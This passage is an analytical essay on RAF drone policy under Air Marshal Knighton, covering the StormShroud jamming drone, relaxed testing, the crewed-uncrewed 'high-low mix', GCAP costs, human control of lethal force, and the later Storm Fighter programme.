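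StormShroud may also not be "completely disposable", as Knighton said Tier 1 drones would be. Leonardo told FlightGlobal that operators can quickly reprogram the jammer when it returns, and that its loss would be "tolerable" if it were destroyed protecting something more valuable. That sounds more like an attritable Tier 2 aircraft. But Janes places the drone at the upper end of Tier 1, which seems fair given its size, and the strategy allows Tier 1 aircraft "one or very few missions", so a drone that returned safely a few times would still fit the definition.

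Crews need the parachute for training in any case, because they would soon run out of drones if every practice flight used one up. In wartime, recovery would make a small stock last much longer. If each mission needs four drones and none return, 24 are enough for six missions. If the enemy destroys a fifth of the drones sent each time, each drone flies five missions on average and the same stock lasts for about 30. The RAF therefore seems able to accept losing StormShroud drones but would prefer to recover them.

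In 2026 the squadron was still developing StormShroud. It flew the drone in Cornwall in February and had exercises planned in Britain and abroad to work out how best to use the drone and its jammer. By July the RAF was also talking about a cheap attack drone called Storm Fire, according to Aviation Week's *Low-Cost RAF Attack Drone Made For Mass Production In Conflict*.

### Less testing and more risk

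Knighton thought the way the RAF had bought StormShroud mattered as well as the drone itself. At DSEI in 2023, he had told companies that the government needed to reward speed and the ability to adapt, "rather than precision and meeting our requirements". He made this case more fully in the Trenchard lecture.

There he argued that, during 30 years without a threat to its existence, Britain had built up an increasingly complex system of regulation, testing and approval that could not keep up with an enemy who might produce a counter within three weeks. The RAF had compared the pace of technological change in past wars with its own pace today, and had looked at the safety margins and evaluation methods used in those wars. He concluded that the RAF would have to "do less testing and live with lower standards of assured performance and quality", according to its published text.

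He did not think this needed new rules. Air regulations already gave the responsible officers "remarkable freedom" to balance risks, and they had to get used to being "risk-sensible", a phrase he took from Lord Haddon-Cave. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into an RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, and he found that a careless safety review had missed the danger. After his report, the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, which later certified Protector. Knighton had worked on Nimrods as a young engineer and would have known this history well. He presumably used the phrase to mean that officers should think about risk, not ignore it.

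The RAF applied this thinking to StormShroud. Its article *StormShroud arrival marks the future of UK Air Combat Power* called the drone one of the RAF's first "high-risk capabilities", brought into service without "excessive time and cost penalties". Knighton told the July 2025 conference that his team had shown "a different attitude towards risk" in both buying and operating the drone. In practice, much of the testing seems to have been postponed until after the in-service date.

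The argument for relaxing regulation is strong for the airframe. The drone carries no crew, and a 25-kilogram aircraft that crashes on a military range does little harm. Delay is also dangerous, because a perfectly tested jammer is useless if the enemy has changed its radars in the meantime. The Royal Air Force strategy allows the service to adjust or skip some regulation only for high-risk operations against a real threat.

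StormShroud's failures may kill someone in another aircraft. A Typhoon pilot who trusts its jamming will fly closer to enemy missiles than would otherwise be sensible. If the jamming doesn't work, the RAF could lose a pilot and a very expensive jet, however cheap the drone was.

Suppose, for illustration, that a jet keeping its distance has a 2 per cent chance of being lost. With a drone jamming, it can go closer, and the risk falls to 1 per cent if the jamming works but rises to 10 per cent if it fails. If the jamming fails with probability p, the overall risk is 1 + 9p per cent, so the pilot is safer without the drone if the jamming fails more than one time in nine. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less often than that, the RAF would need 26 successful trials in a row, since (8/9)²⁶ is just under 0.05.

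That is not many trials for a drone that will stay the same for years. But if the enemy changes its radars every three weeks and each change requires a new set of trials, the RAF would have to run more than one a day, possibly against a radar it can only simulate. So Knighton is probably right that the RAF could not fully test every update during a war. Pilots would then have to know how uncertain it was that the jamming would work, and plan for it to fail.

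Less testing also makes it harder to catch exaggeration. Wigston called the swarm operationally useful in 2022, when the squadron meant to test it had not completed any trials. Knighton did not say in the lecture which tests he would drop. Skipping some checks on a cheap airframe seems reasonable, but the RAF has much less reason to skip tests of whether the jammer works.

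## How he balanced crewed and uncrewed aircraft

The RAF bought StormShroud to protect crewed jets, and Knighton expected crewed jets to remain at the centre of its fighting force when GCAP arrived. He explained how crewed and uncrewed aircraft should fit together in the Trenchard lecture of November 2024.

### The argument of the Trenchard lecture

Knighton started from the small number of fighters. According to the text the Royal Air Force published, it had seven Typhoon squadrons and two F-35 squadrons, with a third F-35 squadron to come. If each squadron has about a dozen aircraft, ten squadrons have about 120 jets, and fewer than that can fly on any given day.

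That number was not going to change much. Knighton said that once Protector and the E-7 Wedgetail, a radar aircraft, entered service at the end of 2025, the RAF would have "pretty much the force we will have to fight with" until GCAP. He expected GCAP to arrive "later in the next decade" and spoke of the next 15 years, which would run to 2039, although the official target was 2035. He may have meant the date when the RAF would have enough of the new fighters to matter. Even the 2025 force came late. Forces News' *We're in a new era of RAF bases being attacked* reports that his successor was still calling in 2026 for Wedgetail to enter operational service quickly.

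Upgrades would help in the meantime. Typhoon, a 1980s design, would get a new radar, better defensive equipment, new weapons and a longer life. The F-35 would improve through a multinational programme that Knighton admitted had "some challenges right now". But China and Russia were building stealth fighters and longer-range missiles, so he thought the RAF also needed GCAP.

Knighton said that even F-35 and GCAP together would not be enough without ACPs. He called a "high-low mix", which combines a few expensive, capable aircraft with many cheaper ones, "the most cost-effective way" to get the combat mass the RAF would need. He added that the US, Australia, Japan, France and Germany were all investing in ACPs, so this was "the last safe moment to commit to ACP" if Britain wanted to keep its lead and win "the market".

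Most of this is persuasive. A small fleet that cannot grow for a decade, facing enemies who keep improving, does need help. The "last safe moment" argument is weaker, because he did not say what would become unsafe a year later, and part of the reason he gave was commercial. It is hard to see what lead Britain had. Boeing and the Australian air force had been developing the MQ-28 since 2019, while Britain had stopped Mosquito before it flew. Knighton was also bidding for money, since he told his audience that he had put his priorities to the government's defence review.

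In the same lecture, he mentioned a cheaper way to add mass. "Modest investment" in spares, weapons, ground equipment and extra crews would let the RAF fly its existing aircraft more. If 60 per cent of 120 jets are ready to fly and better support raises that to 70 per cent, 12 more jets are available, as many as a new squadron would provide. Better support would not, however, make a Typhoon harder to shoot down or replace one that the enemy had destroyed.

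### What the jet does and what the drones do

Knighton told the Mitchell Institute that GCAP would replace Typhoon, not the F-35, and that its main job would be airborne air defence (finding and shooting down enemy aircraft). He expected Europe to have more than 600 F-35s by the early 2030s, most of them not US-operated, and wanted the allies to work out how to use them together to destroy enemy air defences.

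He told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the new fighter would need to be harder to detect, fly further, carry larger missiles with a longer range, and combine a vast amount of information for its pilot. These requirements tend to make an aircraft big and expensive, so the RAF could never expect to have many.

The drones would improve the "lethality and survivability" of these crewed jets. Jammers and decoys like StormShroud help with survivability, and drones can add lethality by carrying extra weapons or finding targets. A fighter that switches on its radar gives away its position, but a drone flying 80 kilometres ahead could use its radar instead and send back what it found. The jet could then keep its radar off and detect targets 80 kilometres further away than it would with the same radar on board. In its ACP strategy, the Royal Air Force also listed drones that relay messages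 into and out of defended areas, and groups of airborne sensors that reorganise themselves when the enemy destroys some of them.

These jobs are useful mostly because they help crewed aircraft. A jammer that opens a path through air defences achieves little if no crewed aircraft flies through it. This is probably why Knighton treated drones as additions to the fighter force, though the reasoning is weaker for a larger drone that could find and attack a target by itself.

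When Richard Drax asked the same day about an uncrewed Tempest, Knighton said that GCAP would be crewed at first because of the 2035 deadline, the technical risks and especially the difficulty of certifying an uncrewed aircraft. He could "absolutely" see an uncrewed version in the longer term.

In October 2025, after Knighton had left the RAF, RUSI's *Lord Trenchard Memorial Speech* (2025) added the argument that it is much easier to automate an aircraft designed for a pilot than to fit a pilot into one designed without. This is a good reason to keep the choice open, but a cockpit and life-support systems would make the aircraft heavier and more expensive. The speech also cited American, Russian and Chinese plans for crewed fighters as confirmation of the RAF's analysis. This is weak confirmation, because air forces watch one another closely and could all be making the same mistake.

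### How many drones for each jet

Drax had also asked Knighton what the ratio of crewed to uncrewed aircraft might be, at the end of a long question about Mosquito, the future force and the first loyal wingman. Knighton dealt with Mosquito, explained the three tiers and promised a usable drone within a year, but did not give a ratio. Drax then asked which tier was the top one and whether Tempest might fly without a pilot. Nobody asked about the ratio again, and no other witness gave one during the session.

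Knighton said the RAF would learn from its experience with small drones "where the price point is that makes sense". He also wanted to see what the Americans concluded from their analysis.

It would have been hard to give a useful ratio of drones to jets in early 2024. A ratio makes much less sense for drones that the RAF might use once than for aircraft that come home. Suppose a force starts with eight jets and 16 reusable drones, and loses 1 per cent of the jets and 10 per cent of the drones on every mission. After ten missions it has about seven jets and between five and six drones, so the ratio has fallen from two drones per jet to less than one. The ratio in a war therefore depends on how fast factories can replace the drones, as well as on how many the RAF buys beforehand.

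Nine months later, however, Knighton said the high-low mix was the most cost-effective way to get mass. To know that, the RAF must have compared mixes with specific ratios. He published no figures, perhaps because they were secret.

An invented example shows how such a comparison might work. With £1.2 billion, the RAF could buy 12 jets at £100 million each. If each jet carries six missiles, the force has 72. For the same money, the RAF could buy eight jets and 16 drones at £25 million each. If each drone carries two missiles, the mixed force has 80 missiles and twice as many aircraft for the enemy to find and shoot at. The mixed force comes out slightly ahead, but a higher drone price could reverse the result.

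The House of Commons Defence Committee's inquiry report, *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2025), found "many unresolved questions" about how to use ACPs with the present and future fleet, and recommended making GCAP flexible enough to work with a range of drones. The ministry agreed that GCAP should be able to adopt new autonomous technology, but did not give a ratio of crewed to uncrewed aircraft either.

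### Who decides to fire

Knighton did not say in the lecture, the podcast or the February 2024 hearing who would decide when armed drones could use their weapons.

At the hearing, Richard Berthon, the ministry's director of future combat air, gave the official view that it would be "foolhardy" to rely only on uncrewed aircraft. He said the airspace would be "hugely contested and denied", and that using force there would require humans, not just an algorithm. He twice qualified this with "at this point", so he was making a judgement about current technology, not stating a permanent rule. Knighton later referred to Berthon's account of how technology might change the aircraft, but did not address his point about force.

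In the strategy, which Knighton did not sign, the RAF aimed for drones that could carry out tasks "without continuous human control". It also wanted automatic target recognition, meaning software on the drone that can identify, for example, a missile launcher. A drone with both capabilities could search an area unsupervised and recognise a launcher, but still need a person's permission to attack. It would also have most of what it needs to attack without permission, and the RAF did not set out when a person would have to approve an attack. The officer who signed the strategy listed the "debate on ethical and legal employment" among the questions still to resolve.

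In June 2026, Knighton, by then Chief of the Defence Staff, said it remained British policy that "humans, not machines, are accountable for decisions", especially decisions about lethal force (Knighton, *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, 2026). He added that the armed forces would not compromise on this.

A commander can be accountable for a drone's attacks without approving each one. For example, a commander might order a drone to destroy any air defence radar it finds in a certain area during the next half hour, and would be accountable for the result even if no one saw the target before the drone hit it. Knighton's words would allow this, but they would also fit a stricter rule under which a person has to approve each attack. His promise of "context appropriate human involvement" in developing AI systems is broad enough to cover both. He was also stating government policy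 nearly a year after leaving the RAF, so the speech is weak evidence of what he thought in 2024.

Knighton's decision to begin with small jamming drones had let the RAF postpone the hardest part of this question, because a jammer does not kill anyone directly. The RAF would have to address it if it used an autonomous jet armed with missiles.

### Jammed links, rising prices and the cost of GCAP

If a person must approve a drone's attacks, the drone needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. In the strategy, the RAF responded by asking for drones that could operate in "disconnected and degraded environments". A drone that loses contact can still act as a decoy, jam a radar or fly home. If it has missiles, it must either hold its fire, which means the enemy can disarm it by jamming, or attack on permission that someone gave earlier.

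Keeping a crewed jet near the drones partly solves the problem of jamming. Being close strengthens a radio link just as it strengthens jamming, so a signal from a jet 20 kilometres away is 100 times stronger than one of the same power from 200 kilometres, and harder to jam. The officer at RUSI compared GCAP to a quarterback, far enough forward to see and direct its drones but not so far that it is in great danger. However, the jet's transmissions may reveal its position, and a pilot under attack may have little attention to spare for several drones. Jamming is therefore a serious objection to armed drones but a much weaker one to the disposable jammers that Knighton put first.

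The price of faster drones threatens the high-low mix more directly. At a given height, the engine power needed to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of speed, so flying twice as fast takes about eight times the power. A drone that keeps up with a Typhoon needs a jet engine, more fuel and a stronger airframe. If the RAF also wants stealth and a good radar, the drone starts to cost as much as a fighter.

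In the example above, a £100 million jet carries six missiles, so a drone carrying two has to cost less than about £33 million to be cheaper per missile. If each drone cost £40 million, the RAF could afford only ten alongside its eight jets, and the mixed force would carry 68 missiles, fewer than the 72 on an all-crewed force.

Knighton understood this, and told MPs that as Tier 2 drones became more expensive, "the economics of that model shift". Judging a drone only by the missiles it carries can also understate its value, because a commander can send it where they would not send a pilot.

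Wartime production is another argument for the mix. The RUSI speaker described this as building in peacetime "what you cannot in war", meaning fighters, and having factories replace simpler drones once the war starts. But this works only if the drones stay simple, which is difficult if they also have to fly with fighters.

The procurement minister told the House of Commons Defence Committee that by February 2024 the government had spent £2 billion on GCAP and committed another £12 billion. The programme would produce no fighters for the RAF's squadrons before 2035. When the committee later asked for timely information about costs, the ministry promised transparency but gave no total in its reply.

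Knighton's evidence as Chief of the Defence Staff strengthens this objection. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *The work of the Chief of Defence Staff* (2026) records that in January 2026 he was asked whether the budget could cover the current programme plus all the additions in the government's defence review, and he replied, "The answer is no." He also said that the Navy and the RAF would have to adjust programmes they could not afford, perhaps through delays or "reductions in numbers". Such reductions would weaken the high-low mix, which was supposed to provide larger numbers.

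The best argument for continuing with GCAP is that Britain could not easily restart a fighter programme after stopping one. Knighton told MPs in 2024 that the country had been losing the skills to design combat aircraft ten years earlier, and that 3,000 people now worked on the future combat air programme. Typhoon will also wear out eventually, however many drones fly beside it. These are good reasons to continue, but they do not show that the RAF can afford enough drones as well.

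### Storm Fighter and the force after Knighton

Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, Knighton's successor, gave the crewed jet the central role. In his first RUSI speech as head of the RAF, in 2026, he described a GCAP aircraft commanding several autonomous ones, moving them and reallocating their weapons during a fight. He presented this as "amplifying" pilots rather than replacing them. Forces News reported that he also said CCAs were "no longer a theory in the thesis of the high/low mix" but essential to any serious air force.

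In July 2026 the government named its programme for such aircraft Storm Fighter. Pollard said in *Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry Luke Pollard MP keynote speech* that Britain would develop autonomous jets to protect and fight alongside Typhoon, F-35 and Tempest. He rejected calls to replace crewed aircraft completely, arguing that Britain, unlike Ukraine, has no land border with Russia and has global commitments that need combat jets. The RAF and the Navy were also testing a jet-powered drone to serve with the F-35B, under Project Vanquish.

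Over four years, the government's Defence Investment Plan provided £8.6 billion for designing and testing GCAP and £1.1 billion for Typhoon, which is to fly well into the 2040s. It also put £5 billion into drones and other uncrewed systems. Pollard gave no separate figure for Storm Fighter. He mentioned autonomous fighter jets straight after the £5 billion, as if they were part of it, but later called the programme an investment "alongside" that sum.

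GCAP therefore gets much more money than all the drones Pollard counted, unless Storm Fighter has a large budget of its own. This fits Knighton's view that the crewed fighter comes first and drones add to it. The RAF is also giving up many drones to fund GCAP, since a tenth of the GCAP money would buy 34 of the £25 million drones in the example.

Smyth also continued Knighton's work on cheap drones. He announced Storm Chrome, an electronic warfare drone, and Storm Fire, a one-way attack drone with a range of 1,000 miles, according to Forces News' *RAF's autonomous fighter programme named Storm Fighter*. Unlike the jamming drones that Knighton had prioritised, Storm Fire can hit targets itself, without a Typhoon following it.

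Some of this continuity is unsurprising, because Knighton was advising ministers as Chief of the Defence Staff while they prepared the plan. His own emphasis had also changed by then. He had hardly mentioned swarms when he ran the RAF, but in his June 2026 speech he made AI drone swarms one of four priorities for a new task force. He also said that current force structures "simply cannot generate sufficient scale" against enemies that use AI.

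Storm Fighter is the biggest departure from Knighton's earlier order of priorities. In 2024 he wanted to start with disposable drones and move up to larger ones only as technology improved and prices fell. StormShroud did come first, but the RAF was still learning how to use it when the government launched Storm Fighter, about 15 months after StormShroud entered service. Pollard did not say how much each Storm Fighter would cost, so it is unclear whether prices had fallen enough to meet Knighton's condition or ministers had decided not to wait.
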